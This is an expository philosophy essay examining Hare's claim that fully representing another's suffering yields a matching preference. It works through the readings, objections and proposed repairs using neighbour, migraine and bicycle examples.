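# Does fully representing another's suffering entail preferring that it stop?

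## Hare's claim and three ways to read it

Richard Mervyn Hare (1919–2002) was an English moral philosopher who looked for a way to answer moral questions by reasoning. In *Moral Thinking* (1981), he argued that nobody can fully know another person's suffering without acquiring a preference, as strong as the sufferer's, about what should happen to himself if he were in the sufferer's place. A preference here is any state that disposes a person towards one outcome over another. Other preferences can outweigh the acquired one.

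The claim is in tension with Hare's view, which he shared with David Hume, that facts alone need not motivate anybody. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Mervyn Hare* explains that, for Hare, sincere assent to a purely factual statement includes no desire. That a neighbour is in pain is a fact, yet Hare claims that anybody who knows such a fact well enough ends up wanting something.

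Southan (2017) writes in *Peter Singer, R.M. Hare, and the Trouble With Logical Consistency* that philosophers now largely reject Hare's theory of ethics, though his student Peter Singer often relies on it in arguments about animals and global suffering. One can examine Hare's claim about suffering without accepting the rest of his theory, but it is hard to see exactly what he meant without knowing why he needed the claim.

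### Universal prescriptivism

Hare's theory goes by the name of universal prescriptivism, after two features that he found in moral language.

In his first book, *The Language of Morals* (1952), Hare argued that moral judgements prescribe, meaning that they tell people what to do. "Ruth ought to turn the music down" entails the imperative "Let Ruth turn the music down", and whoever sincerely accepts the judgement also accepts the imperative. Rønnow-Rasmussen reports in *Logic, Facts and Representation* (1993) that Hare thought it a tautology that anyone who sincerely assents to a command addressed to himself carries it out, if the moment has come and he is physically and psychologically able. Hare also explained desire as assent to an imperative, so on his view a moral judgement expresses what the speaker wants, much as a factual statement expresses what the speaker believes. People do admit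 that they ought to do things and then not do them. Hare's first answer was that such people are either psychologically unable to act or using "ought" in a weakened sense.

Moral judgements are also universalizable, which means that a judgement about a situation must stay the same when the people in it exchange roles. In Rønnow-Rasmussen's example, anybody who thinks that Fred ought to give money to Oxfam must also prescribe giving the money himself if he were in exactly Fred's circumstances, with Fred's desires and beliefs. A universal principle can be as detailed and narrow as one likes, provided that it mentions no particular individual. It therefore cannot make an exception for the speaker just because he is the speaker.

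Hare named one more feature, that moral principles override all others in a conflict. Rønnow-Rasmussen finds that it plays no vital part in the argument, and Daskal (2019) agrees in *Rethinking Hare's Analysis of Moral Thinking*.

Hare hoped to derive preference utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that best satisfies everyone's preferences taken together, from prescriptivity, universalizability and knowledge of the facts. Munzer (1984), in *Intuition and Security in Moral Philosophy*, quotes the passage in which Hare connects them. Hare argues that to have a preference is to accept a prescription, so a person who thinks in prescriptions has to attend to what people prefer. Moral principles also cannot refer to particular individuals, so that person has to give equal preferences equal attention, whoever holds them. Hare reserved this kind of thinking, which he called critical,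 for choosing everyday moral rules and settling conflicts between them. He thought people do better to follow the rules most of the time.

### From the debtor to "Another's Sorrow"

Hare first offered a more modest argument, without the utilitarian conclusion, in *Freedom and Reason* (1963). It is built on a case that Price (2004) retells in *Richard Mervyn Hare*. A owes money to B, B owes money to C, and the law lets creditors put their debtors in prison. If B only says "I will put A in prison", there may be no argument to give him. But if he says that he *ought* to, he commits himself to a principle that also applies to C, and he will hardly be willing to add "Let C put me in prison". Hare thought the argument still worked if B owed nobody anything, since B would still have to prescribe his own imprisonment for the case in which he was in A's position.

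This argument works only if B dislikes prison, and nothing in it guarantees that he does. Hare recognized this and allowed that a "fanatic", someone committed to an ideal at any cost to himself, could accept the consequence and carry on. Baron (2023), in *Richard M. Hare*, gives the example of a persecutor who endorses burning heretics, including himself if he turned out to be one. On Hare's 1963 view, then, two people could still disagree about a moral question when neither had made a mistake in logic or got a fact wrong.

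*Moral Thinking* was meant to remove that possibility, largely through the claim about suffering in chapter 5, "Another's Sorrow". A rational person must know the relevant facts, including what other people prefer and how strongly. If fully knowing such facts brings an equally strong preference about one's own treatment in their place, the persecutor cannot simply say that he would not mind the fire. Either he has acquired the heretic's aversion, for the case in which he is the heretic, or he does not yet know what burning is like for the heretic. Hare had to assume the dislike in the debtor's case, but here it follows from knowledge.

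### The music and the migraine

Suppose Ruth is playing loud music and wants to continue. Her neighbour Tom can hear it through the wall, and he wants it stopped because he has a migraine that only silence will relieve. Rabinowicz (2009), in *Preference Utilitarianism by Way of Preference Change?*, represents the strength of a preference as a number, which is positive if the preference favours the act in question and negative if it opposes it. Ruth's preference for playing the music is +4 and Tom's is −6. The sum is −2, so a preference utilitarian will tell Ruth to turn it off.

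Using these numbers assumes that different people's preferences can be measured on a single scale. Rabinowicz calls this assumption highly contentious and notes that Hare more or less took it for granted. Tom's −6 also measures only how much he wants relief from the pain. Hare left unresolved whether to count a different sort of preference, such as Tom's disapproval of Ruth's diet or taste in music. Suffering is the easier case because a sufferer's wish for relief concerns his own present experience.

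In *Hare and Moral Thinking*, Lebon breaks Hare's argument into numbered steps. The relevant steps, applied to Ruth and Tom, are as follows.

1. To judge rationally what she ought to do, Ruth must know the relevant facts, among them that Tom wants the music stopped with strength 6.
2. If she knows this, she must know that in exactly his position she too would want it stopped with strength 6.
3. She cannot know that unless she *now* wants, with strength 6, that the music stop in the imagined case where she is in his position.
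4. A moral judgement has to cover the actual case and the imagined one alike, so she must turn her preference about the imagined case into a preference about the actual case.
5. She now has +4 and −6 to weigh against each other, and can sincerely say only that the music ought to stop.

Steps 1 to 3 come from chapter 5 of *Moral Thinking*, and steps 4 and 5 come from chapter 6. The American philosopher Allan Gibbard gave step 3 its usual name, the conditional reflection principle.

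Steps 2 and 3 involve different kinds of preference that are easy to confuse. The preference in step 2 is hypothetical. Ruth would have it if she were in Tom's position, but step 2 does not imply that she has it now. The preference in step 3 is conditional. She has it now, and it concerns what should happen in an imaginary situation. Rønnow-Rasmussen stresses that a conditional preference in this sense is a real, present desire, even though the situation is imaginary.

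Hare also means "exactly his position" strictly. Ruth has to imagine having Tom's body, temperament, desires and migraine. If she imagined sitting in his flat as herself, with her love of loud music and her resistance to headaches, she would learn only how the noise would seem to her.

In Hare's own, milder example, a motorist wants to move somebody's bicycle to make room for his car, and the cyclist has a slight aversion to his doing so. Hare compares this with a case in which the bicycle belongs to the motorist, who moves it because having nowhere to park would be a bigger nuisance than moving it. Hare thinks the motorist should treat the cyclist's bicycle in the same way. In his view, once the motorist fully knows the cyclist's preference, he has acquired a matching one, so the conflict between two people has become one between two of the motorist's own preferences.

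### Three readings

People often say things like "If you really knew what he was going through, you'd turn it off," and Hare can sound as if he were proving them right. But such a remark could mean at least three different things.

1. The imagined-case reading: Ruth comes to prefer that the music stop in the imagined case where she is Tom.
2. The actual-case reading: Ruth comes to have some preference that the pain of the actual Tom, next door, should stop.
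3. The action reading: Ruth prefers, all things considered, that Tom's pain stop, and she turns the music off.

Hare's principle covers only the imagined case. Ruth might sincerely satisfy it and still go back to her speakers. If asked how she feels about having that headache herself, with that noise coming through the wall, she would recoil and want very much to be spared it. But she knows she is on the other side of the wall, and the principle does not require her to want the actual headache to stop.

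On the actual-case reading, she is no longer indifferent to Tom, but the reading doesn't specify how much she cares. If her wish for his relief has a strength of 1, her +4 preference for the music outweighs it, and she plays on with some regret. Only the action reading guarantees that Tom gets any quiet.

Hare could not have held the action reading as a general truth, as his own bicycle example shows. The motorist who fully knows the cyclist's aversion still moves the bicycle, because his need to park is stronger. If Tom had only a slight headache and his preference stood at −3, a perfectly informed Ruth would also reach the end of Hare's argument and go on playing. Hare does think that full knowledge can lead to action, but only with the later steps of his argument, and only if the balance of preferences favours that action. The person must also make moral judgements. Hare conceded that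 his argument cannot sway an amoralist, who makes none.

Hare moves from one reading to another in a way that is easy to miss. In a passage that Baron reprints, he asks whether someone who has "fully represented to himself" the situation of black people kept in subjection can "go on willing that they should be so treated". This question is about real people and what the racist wills for them. Hare answers that a racist who has done this will want to be spared such treatment in the event that he is black himself. That preference is about the racist in an imagined case. To return to the real people, Hare appeals to universalizability, arguing that the new preference is inconsistent with the universal form of the racist's maxim.

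### Four grades of representing a pain

The other half of the claim, "fully representing", is just as open to interpretation. Ruth might represent Tom's migraine in any of four ways, which differ in how much of the pain, or of anything like it, must be present in her.

1. Describing it. She can say truly that Tom has a throbbing pain on one side of his head, that noise makes it worse, and that he wants the music off. She could have copied all this from a doctor's letter.
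2. Predicting its effects. She can work out what the pain will make Tom do: draw the curtains, cancel his evening, bang on the wall at ten o'clock, pay a good deal for an hour's silence. She might be very good at this and never have had a headache.
3. Simulating it. She works out Tom's state by producing a similar state in herself. She imagines the bass from the inside of a skull that already hurts, and reads off from her own reaction how bad it must be. Simulation in this sense is a way of finding something out, and the word by itself does not settle whether the state she produces has any pull on what she does next.
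4. Feeling something like it. Ruth actually hurts, or is in a distress that resembles Tom's, and she minds it as one minds a pain of one's own.

A person need not go through these grades in order. Someone might wince at Tom's face before she could describe what was wrong with him, and a skilled predictor might never simulate anything. But the claim means something different at each grade. It would be remarkable if a bare description of a migraine gave Ruth a new preference as strong as Tom's, but much less so if feeling something like the migraine did, because a state she minds already includes a preference.

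Hare wanted more than description or prediction. In a sentence that Rabinowicz quotes, he refers to knowledge of the "extent and quality" of others' suffering, and Rønnow-Rasmussen likewise describes the thinker as representing to himself what it is like to be in the other person's shoes. Full representation therefore has to include what the pain is like for Tom. It is harder to say whether Ruth can represent this by simulating the pain or has to feel something like it. But Lebon's numbered version mentions only that Tom has a preference and how strong it is, which Tom could simply tell her.

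## From what I would want to what I now want

Tom could put a note through Ruth's door saying that he has a migraine, wants the music off and would pay forty pounds for an hour of silence. Ruth would then know a good deal about what Tom wants. But according to Hare's principle, she can't fully know it unless she wants something herself.

### The two propositions

On pages 95 and 96 of *Moral Thinking*, Hare compares two propositions, which Rønnow-Rasmussen reproduces. With Ruth and Tom filled in, they are:

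1. Ruth now prefers, with strength 6, that the music stop in the case where she is in Tom's situation.
2. If Ruth were in Tom's situation, she would prefer, with strength 6, that the music stop.

Proposition 2 describes a hypothetical preference, and proposition 1 a conditional one. Hare claims that Ruth cannot know both that proposition 2 is true and what being in that situation would be like unless proposition 1 is also true. On page 99 he generalizes the claim, using the first person: I cannot know how much and in what way others suffer, or what moves them, "without having equal motivations with regard to what should happen to me" in their place.

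"Equal" covers both direction and strength. If Ruth imagines being Tom and finds that she would like the music on in that case, she has the direction wrong. If she would like it off, but only with strength 2, she has the strength wrong. By Hare's standard, she then still doesn't fully know how bad the evening is for Tom.

Hare links 1 to *knowing* 2, not to 2 itself. If Ruth had never heard of Tom, 2 could still be true of her while she had no preference about his evening. Ruth also doesn't have to come to share Tom's tastes. In Rønnow-Rasmussen's example, a man who dislikes opera represents to himself the situation of someone who longs to hear *Rigoletto*. On Hare's principle, he acquires a desire to hear it in the case where he is that person, but he can go on disliking opera in his own life.

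The person also has to be thinking about what she knows. Rønnow-Rasmussen follows the Swedish philosopher Ingmar Persson in speaking of "representations" instead of beliefs, because people hold many beliefs that they are not thinking about. Ruth may have known for years that Tom gets migraines, but the principle applies to her only when she is thinking about what having one would be like.

Hare calls the principle a conceptual truth, meaning that it holds because of the concepts involved, like the claim that every widow has been married. He isn't predicting that people who vividly imagine pain will tend to be moved. If somebody described Tom's migraine perfectly but had no preference about undergoing it, Hare would deny that she knew what it was like. This protects the principle from psychological evidence, but because a conceptual truth has no exceptions, a single coherent case of full knowledge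 without the matching preference would refute it.

The principle also departed from Hare's earlier approach. Coetzee (1992), in *Form and Substance in R.M. Hare's Utilitarianism*, points out that Hare had previously claimed to need only the logic of moral words to defend utilitarianism. The principle relies on "know" and "I", which are not moral words. If it is true, it therefore applies even to an amoralist who refuses to say "ought", since he can hardly avoid knowing things or thinking about himself.

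Hare supports the principle with a claim about suffering, a claim about knowledge and a claim about the word "I".

### Suffering and wanting it to stop

In his statement on page 99, Hare mentions other people's sufferings and then, "in general", their motivations and preferences, as though suffering were one of these. He had worked out his reason for treating it this way long before, in *Pain and Evil* (1964), a symposium in which he wrote the first paper and the philosopher P. L. Gardiner replied. There Hare argued against the view that pain is by definition something that people dislike.

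Hare divides the words for such experiences into three groups. Some refer only to a sensation, as he thinks "pain" sometimes does. Others also imply that the person dislikes the sensation, as "agony" does and "pain" does at other times. A third group, which includes "suffering", "distress" and "discomfort", implies dislike without referring to any particular sensation. For example, a person can suffer from tickling or stifling, which are not pains.

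Hare thinks people can also have pain without suffering. Most people could draw a needle gently across their skin, distinctly feel pain and not dislike it. Hare describes a man who dives into cold water repeatedly until he no longer minds it, although it feels just as cold. He then imagines a fakir on a bed of nails who has every sensation that Hare would have there, apart from the dislike. He also cites surgeons' reports of lobotomy patients who said their pain was as intense as before but no longer bothered them. He admits that these reports are obscure, but he only needs such cases to be possible, since he is asking whether pain and dislike are logically connected.

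Suffering is different because it includes dislike, and Hare says he cannot dislike something "without, *pro tanto*, wanting it to stop". *Pro tanto* means "as far as that goes", and Hare adds that he may want other things more. So nobody suffers without wanting, to some extent, the suffering to stop. Ruth cannot sincerely describe Tom as suffering and still wonder whether he dislikes it.

This much seems right, although philosophers still disagree about how pain and suffering are related. In *Suffering Pains*, Massin agrees that they are distinct but denies that one can define pain as a bodily sensation that somebody suffers. That counts against Hare's second sense of "pain", but not against the link between suffering and wanting relief. Gardiner accepted much of Hare's case but thought Hare understated how far the dislike of pain shapes people's whole outlook and their dealings with one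 another.

But only Tom has the preference so far. If Ruth knows that he is suffering, she knows that somebody has a preference of strength 6 for silence, but it doesn't follow that she has one too. She can know that a man believes the earth is flat without believing it herself. Hare's 1964 paper contains a warning that applies to his later argument. He replied to philosophers who wanted to get from the fact of a sensation to an evaluation by logic alone, "Logic cannot make me suffer." It is no clearer how logic could make Ruth want the music off. Hare was aware of this problem, and Rønnow-Rasmussen notes that he explicitly denied deriving prescriptions from facts about what other people prefer.

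The phrase *pro tanto* adds another complication. Hare mentions people who dislike a pain but accept it willingly because they think it purges them of sin. Suppose Ruth fully represents such a penitent's situation. According to the principle, she acquires both his wish that the pain stop and his stronger wish that it continue. On balance she now prefers that, if she were the penitent, nobody should relieve her. Fully representing somebody's suffering would then leave her preferring that it continue, because the principle gives her the sufferer's overall preference.

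### Knowing what it would be like

Hare uses his claim about knowledge to argue from Tom's preference to a matching preference in Ruth. In a 1988 reply to critics, quoted by Rønnow-Rasmussen, Hare discusses someone who says that he will want not to be whipped. Hare remarks that anyone can say the words, "but we shall not really be thinking what it would be like" unless we have a desire not to be whipped in that situation.

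The idea is attractive because minding a whipping is a large part of what being whipped is like. If Ruth read Tom's note and said cheerfully, "Strength 6, how dreadful for him," most people would feel that she had no idea what he was going through. On Hare's view, Ruth has registered a number but left out the urgency of wanting the pain to end.

But there are two ways of including that urgency. Ruth might represent how strongly the pain makes Tom want relief, or she might be moved by an equally strong want of her own. Hare's remark about the whip is plausible because knowledge of the whip plainly requires the first, but his principle needs the second. Rønnow-Rasmussen describes, for another purpose, a smoker who has just put out a cigarette. He no longer wants one, but he knows from experience that he will in about an hour, and he would like to have the willpower not to give in. He seems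 to know very well what the craving is like, yet he now prefers that it go unsatisfied. Whether people can hold a state like this in mind "offline", without its usual effects on choice, is partly a question for psychology.

Hare's account of how people learn about each other makes his position harder to defend. He thought people mostly work out what others experience by analogy, from the similarity of their bodies and circumstances to their own, and sometimes from what others tell them. He did not think imagination supplies this information, and he called it a common source of error. So Ruth has to get the facts about Tom's migraine from a source other than imagination, and imagining it correctly consists in representing those facts to herself. But suppose two neighbours have the same evidence about Tom, describe his pain in the same words and predict his behaviour equally well, but only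 one of them has acquired a preference that the pain stop. It is hard to name a fact about Tom that the other has missed.

Hare does have an answer. He says the principle is a conceptual truth "in the sense of 'know' that moral thinking demands". If knowing in that sense includes having the preference, then nobody can know without having it. But Hare's argument began from the premise that a rational person must take account of the relevant facts, which sounds harmless because it seems to require only ordinary knowledge. If he means the richer kind, he has to explain why it would be irrational to judge without it, since a person who lacks it may still know everything Tom could have put in his note.

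Even if Hare is right about the direction of the preference, the whip example doesn't show that what I now want must be as strong as what I would want. Someone who shrinks from the thought of a whipping has some aversion to it, but hardly anyone shrinks from the thought as strongly as they would from the whip. Hare could reply that a desire's strength isn't how intense it feels. Rønnow-Rasmussen reads him this way, and quotes an essay in which Hare explains the more intense of two conflicting desires as the one the person acts on. But Ruth will never act in the case where she is Tom, so this explanation gives her no way to tell whether her conditional preference has strength 6 or strength 2. If she reports a 2, Hare can say that she hasn't fully represented the migraine, but he has no independent way to check.

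### The prescriptive "I"

Hare's most original support is a claim about the word "I". He agrees that people use it partly to describe, since they connect it with having a certain brain, memories and personality. But he thinks it also has a prescriptive element. By calling some person "I", a speaker expresses much more concern for satisfying that person's preferences than for satisfying other people's.

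Hare's example is a visit to the dentist. He says that to think of the person about to go as myself is already to prefer that this person not suffer in the way I expect. Suppose Ruth reads in the dentist's diary that the three o'clock patient needs an extraction. She thinks, "Poor thing," and turns the page. Then she remembers that she is the three o'clock patient. The extraction is no worse than it was a moment ago, but she now has a strong preference about it.

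Hare thinks something similar happens when Ruth imagines being Tom. She thinks, "If *I* were in that situation, I would want the music off," and by thinking of the sufferer as herself, she adopts his preference. Hare hopes this preserves Hume's view that facts alone need not motivate, because Ruth's new preference comes from her use of "I" rather than from facts about Tom.

The imagined sufferer has Tom's body, memories and character, so he may not be Ruth at all. Rønnow-Rasmussen discusses an objection by C. C. W. Taylor, who argued that nobody can imagine a situation in which Smith was Napoleon, because nothing would count as one. Hare replies that "I" differs from a proper name. The name "Jones" implies some of Jones's properties, so supposing Jones to be exactly like Smith may be contradictory. "I" implies almost none, and Hare points out that everybody would understand a sign on a stove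 saying "I am hot".

Rønnow-Rasmussen accepts this reply somewhat reluctantly, but it creates a problem for the claim about concern. If Ruth can imagine being anyone, because "I" requires her to keep none of her own properties, it is unclear why she should be specially concerned about the person she imagines being. When she dreads the dentist, by contrast, the future patient has her body and her memories. Coetzee argues that the states Ruth is supposed to adopt when she reverses roles are not properly her own, and that this leaves a gap in Hare's account of how she becomes motivated.

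Rønnow-Rasmussen's main criticism draws on Hare's earlier work on language. Hare had explained a word's prescriptive meaning by what people do with sentences containing it. "Ought" has such a meaning because a speaker who says "You ought to pay" is typically telling somebody to pay. But "I" appears in all kinds of sentences, including ones like "I had toast for breakfast" that don't tell anybody to do anything.

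Hare's view of conditional sentences makes the difficulty sharper. The American philosopher John Searle had objected that nobody commends a thing by saying "If this is good, then ...", even though "good" means the same there as elsewhere. Hare agreed that the speaker commends nothing, and said that the commendation was only "in the offing". "If I were in Tom's situation, I would want the music off" is also a conditional sentence, so on Hare's own account of prescribing, Ruth can think it without prescribing anything. She would be prescribing if she thought, "Let the music stop if I am ever in Tom's situation," but that thought already expresses the preference in proposition 1, which Hare was trying to establish.

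Even if "I" does have some prescriptive meaning in ordinary speech, Rønnow-Rasmussen, who credits the point to Persson, asks why Ruth couldn't use a purely descriptive "I" instead. When opponents pointed to words that seemed to commit a speaker to an attitude, Hare himself replied that people can always start using an evaluative word in a merely descriptive way. If Ruth can do this with "I", she can know all about the case in which she is Tom without having any preference about it.

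A defender of Hare might answer that such a pronoun would no longer be the one people use to think about their own lives. It would be strange to hear somebody say, "It will be me in the chair, but I have no view about whether it hurts." But the strangeness shows only that nearly everyone cares about what will happen to them. In *Pain and Evil*, Hare wrote that trying to turn a well-established contingent truth like this into a logical one is among the oldest temptations in philosophy.

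The pronoun "I" also doesn't guarantee concern of the right strength. Hare speaks of a "considerably greater concern" for the person one calls "I" than for others. Suppose Ruth cares about a stranger's headache with strength 1 and about her own imagined headache with strength 3. Her concern for herself is considerably greater, but still only half of Tom's 6.

### Preferences that nobody wants to inherit

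Even if these supports were stronger, the principle would give the wrong result in some cases. Rabinowicz asks the reader to imagine having a sadistic disposition. Ruth knows that if she were a sadist she would want to cause pain, but this doesn't make her now want her sadistic self to cause pain. She probably hopes that somebody would stop her. Rabinowicz's explanation is that people don't endorse a hypothetical preference that they now judge to be corrupt or irrational.

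Hare could say that Ruth does acquire the sadist's preference but has a stronger one against cruelty, so the first never shows. That would rescue the principle, but it is hard to believe. When people's preferences conflict, they usually feel some regret about the one they don't satisfy. Ruth need not feel any regret that the imagined sadist is disappointed, and the only reason to credit her with his preference is that the principle requires it.

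A wish for one's own execution raises the same doubt. The wish might depend on a false belief, such as the person's belief that he committed a murder that never happened. Or it might depend on values that the person imagining the case rejects, such as a code of honour that demands death for a small disgrace. In both cases, it seems that someone can know he would have the wish without now wanting to be executed if the case arises.

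Hare deals with the false belief by counting only preferences that would survive what the American philosopher Richard Brandt called cognitive psychotherapy, which means exposing a desire to logic and the facts. Rønnow-Rasmussen gives the example of someone who wants to spend the winter in the south of Sweden only to ski. It seldom snows there, so learning this ought to remove the desire. Likewise, the man who wrongly believes he is a murderer would stop wanting to be executed once he learned that there had been no murder.

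This correction changes the principle, however. Ruth now has to take on the preference she would have in Tom's place if she were also better informed, and the real Tom may never have that preference. The Danish philosopher Peter Sandøe describes people who refuse to give blood because they fear getting AIDS from it, some of whom will never understand that the procedure is safe. Rønnow-Rasmussen is inclined to agree with Sandøe that it would sometimes be wrong to disregard their actual aversion in favour of a preference they will never have.

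Information doesn't help at all with the code of honour. Hare says that even bizarre preferences count in full if they survive knowledge of the facts, because they matter to the people who have them. It seems to follow that Ruth, once she understands the man of honour, must want to be executed in the case where she is him.

Philip Pettit and Michael Smith raise a similar problem about Socrates, whose friends do not want him to drink the hemlock. He thinks that drinking it is the only virtuous option and that his friends do not see this, so it is unclear why learning that he would share their preference in their position should move him. Rønnow-Rasmussen answers that critical thinking excludes Socrates' belief about virtue, and that if Hare's principle is a conceptual truth, Socrates will acquire his friends' preferences anyway. This is a fair account of Hare's commitments, but it assumes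 the principle, so it cannot help anyone who doubts the principle because of cases like this.

Daskal responds to doubts about the principle by restricting it. He thinks people can keep a critical distance from prescriptions, so Ruth can recognize what she would prescribe in someone else's position without now prescribing it. He is unsure whether she can keep the same distance from a preference, and Hare thinks she cannot. Daskal therefore builds his argument on moral prescriptions. Ruth has to adopt, for the imagined case, only the prescriptions she would make there if she were properly informed about facts and values. She uses her present views to judge what counts as properly informed.

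This rules out both wishes for execution. It can also require Ruth to show more concern for people than they show for themselves. If Tom's upbringing had taught him that his pain doesn't matter, she would have to consider what he would prescribe if he recognized his own worth. Daskal doesn't claim that the restricted argument leads all the way to utilitarianism, but he thinks it puts important limits on what people can consistently judge.

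But the restriction leaves Ruth to judge which preferences rest on false values, so it leaves the persecutor who burns heretics to judge this too. Hare wanted full knowledge to give the persecutor the heretic's preferences, but the restriction lets him discount any that rest on values he considers false. For example, he can refuse to adopt the heretic's wish to go on preaching, on the ground that no properly informed person would have it.

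### A demand of rationality instead

Rabinowicz suggests that the principle might be a requirement of rationality rather than a conceptual truth. Ruth could then know exactly what Tom's migraine is like without having the matching preference, but she would be irrational, much as a person with inconsistent beliefs is. Rabinowicz describes the requirement as a condition on "ideally self-integrated and self-confident preferrers".

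This version of the principle has a well-known counterpart for beliefs. If I know what I would believe in some situation, I should now have the same belief, with the same confidence, conditional on that situation arising. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen defended this requirement with a Dutch book argument, which shows that anyone who violates it will accept a set of bets that guarantees a loss.

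Suppose Ruth thinks that if tomorrow is cloudy there is a 50% chance of rain. She also knows that if it is cloudy she will put the chance at 80%. A bookmaker who knows this can proceed as follows.

1. Today he buys a ticket from Ruth for £50. She will owe him £100 if it rains, but they cancel the deal if the day isn't cloudy. At 50%, this strikes her as fair.
2. If the day is cloudy, he sells her an identical ticket for £80. At 80%, this strikes her as fair too. The two tickets cancel out, and she has lost £30.
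3. So far she loses only if it is cloudy, so today he also offers her a bet on the clouds. If she thinks there is a 10% chance of cloud, she will accept a bet that pays her £9 if it is cloudy and costs her £1 if it isn't.

Ruth now loses £21 if it is cloudy and £1 if it is clear. She loses money whatever the weather, although every bet looked fair to her when she made it.

The bookmaker can be certain of a profit only if Ruth thinks there is some chance of cloud. If she thought there was none, she would not risk any money on a clear day. Rabinowicz suggested in 1989 that a similar argument might support the conditional reflection of preferences, but his later paper explains why it cannot support Hare's use of the principle. The probability that Ruth will ever be in exactly Tom's position, with his body and his mind, is zero, so no bookmaker could ever profit from her preferences about being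 Tom, however odd they are.

This removes the most obvious way to show that Ruth would be irrational to ignore the principle, though it doesn't prove that she would be rational. The word "self-confident" is also a problem, because a person who thinks she would be corrupt or confused in some situation has good reason not to trust what she would want there. Rønnow-Rasmussen reports a similar argument by Persson that if I expect a later preference to depend on a poorer grasp of things than I have now, it is hardly prudent to let it overrule my present one.

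### Whether the aversion to pain is different

Ruth can reject the sadist's preference because it is cruel, and the two wishes for execution because they depend on a false belief or a bad code, but it is harder to find anything wrong with Tom's wish that his migraine stop. He can know that it will do him no lasting damage and still want it to end. Hare provisionally left three kinds of preference out of moral thinking: irrational ones, imprudent ones, and "external" ones, which are about something other than one's own experiences. Tom's preference is about his own experience at the present moment, so it doesn't belong to any of these kinds.

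A mistake could still affect how strong Tom's preference is. Suppose he fears he has a brain tumour, and a normal scan would bring his preference from −6 to −4. He would still want the music off, but if Ruth has to consider only his informed preference, it would balance her own +4 for the music, and by Hare's sum she would no longer have to turn it off.

People can also disapprove of an aversion to pain. Hare begins his 1964 paper by recalling that some philosophers denied that pain was an evil, and cites Marcus Aurelius. A winter swimmer who has trained herself to enjoy icy water could now see her old horror of it as softness. She might well prefer that nobody let her out early if she were soft again. Daskal has this kind of critical distance in mind.

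It is much harder to take that attitude to severe pain. The swimmer may wish she minded migraines less, but if she had one and minded it terribly, she would presumably want it to stop. Wishing to be free of an aversion is different from wanting somebody to ignore it. In the sadist's case, Ruth wants not to have the desire, and she also wants nobody to satisfy it if she does have it.

So the aversion to severe pain doesn't seem to be one of the exceptions, at least for most people. This doesn't show that Hare's general principle is true, because his claims about knowledge and about the word "I" apply to every preference. If they implied that Ruth must adopt Tom's aversion, they would also imply that she must adopt the sadist's desire. The difference between the two cases has to come from suffering itself, which includes a wish for relief, and from Ruth having nothing against that wish. She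 already dislikes pain and sees no reason to mind it less when it is Tom's.

That is plausible for Ruth, and probably for most people. It even raises some difficulty for the persecutor, who can dismiss the heretic's creed but is presumably afraid of fire himself. If he thinks honestly about burning, he will prefer not to burn in the case where he is the heretic. But he can admit this and still light the fire, because he knows he isn't the heretic.

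## From the imagined case to the actual sufferer

Suppose Hare is right so far. Ruth has fully represented Tom's evening, and she now wants, with strength 6, the music to stop in the case where she is Tom. She still wants, with strength 4, to play it in her actual case. Hare thinks she has to weigh these preferences against each other, as she would any two conflicting desires of her own, but it isn't clear that they conflict.

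### Why Ruth can have both

When the motorist moves his own bicycle to make room for his car, he has two desires about one parking space. He can't park and also leave the bicycle where it is, so he can satisfy only one of them. Ruth's preferences, however, are about two different situations. If she keeps playing, she satisfies her preference about the actual situation without frustrating the other, which is about a situation in which she is Tom.

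Rabinowicz calls this the no-conflict problem and credits it to G. F. Schueler (1984) and Persson (1989). Many everyday preferences work the same way. Someone who wants an umbrella if it rains and sunglasses if it's bright can leave the umbrella at home on a bright day without going against either preference.

Even if Tom's migraine were a hundred times as bad, giving Ruth an aversion of strength 600 to hearing the music as Tom, she could still play it tonight without acting against that aversion. Coetzee likewise traces Hare's difficulties to his attempt to settle conflicts between people the way one person settles a conflict between her own desires.

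### Making the two cases match

Hare's answer is universalizability. Ruth can't judge both that she ought to play the music and that it ought to stop in the case where she is Tom, because the two cases differ only in who occupies which position. To make a moral judgement, she must arrive at one preference that covers both cases.

On Rabinowicz's reading of Hare, she does this by taking one of her preferences, extending it to the other case, and seeing whether it is strong enough to survive there.

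1. Ruth extends her +4 for the music to the case where she is Tom. There it meets her −6 and loses.
2. She extends the −6 to the actual case. There it meets her +4 and wins.

She can now prescribe that the music stop in both cases, which is also what a preference utilitarian would tell her to do. She ends up with a preference about the actual Tom that is strong enough to make her turn the music off.

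But suppose Tom has only a slight headache, and his preference is −3. Ruth extends her +4 to the imagined case, where it outweighs the −3, and so she reaches a uniform prescription. The preferences conflict only in the imagined case, and she never acquires any preference about Tom's actual headache, not even a weak one. The same is true of Hare's motorist, who tests his wish to park against the cyclist's aversion only in a case where he is the cyclist.

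It is also unclear why Ruth's +4 should count at all in the case where she is Tom. Hare said that thinking of somebody as "I" already means endorsing that person's preferences. The entry on Hare in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a problem for this using the example of Napoleon, who never wanted to lose at Waterloo. If "I" commits me fully to his wishes, I can't prescribe his defeat in the case where I am Napoleon, and so I can't prescribe the defeat of all men like him. Hare needs a weaker commitment, which gives Napoleon's wishes some weight but no more than the wishes of anybody else whose place I might take. The entry questions whether Hare can prove that the logic of "ought" and "I" leads to exactly this weaker commitment.

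### Two students and a bicycle

Even if Ruth may extend her preferences in this way, the method fails when more than two people are involved. In Rabinowicz's example, two students, John and Mary, are waiting to meet him at his office. He would rather cycle there than drive, with strength 4. The students would rather not wait, so John's preference about his cycling is −3 and Mary's is −2. The three preferences add up to −1, so a preference utilitarian would tell him to take the car.

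Hare's method gives the opposite answer. Rabinowicz can extend his preference of +4 to the case where he is John, where it outweighs −3, and to the case where he is Mary, where it outweighs −2. If he instead extends John's −3 to the actual case, his own +4 outweighs it. The students' preferences are together stronger than his, but he compares his with only one of theirs at a time.

The method lets the strongest single preference win, regardless of how many people are on each side. Suppose fifty people in Ruth's building have headaches, and each wants silence with strength 3. Ruth keeps playing, because her +4 is stronger than any one of their preferences. The method isn't biased against sufferers as such, since a single person with a −6 migraine could silence a concert that a thousand people were enjoying at +5.

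Hare did not want this result. He thought conflicts among many people would reduce to conflicts within one person, just as conflicts between two people do. Philosophers have proposed several repairs that give the weaker preferences their weight, and each one adds an assumption.

### Pretending not to know

Persson's repair uses a "veil of ignorance", a device used by the philosopher John Rawls and the economist John Harsanyi. Once Rabinowicz has acquired his three preferences, he pretends not to know whether he is himself, John or Mary. He treats the three possibilities as equally likely and chooses the act with the highest expected value. Cycling has an expected value of (4 − 3 − 2)/3 = −1/3, so he drives.

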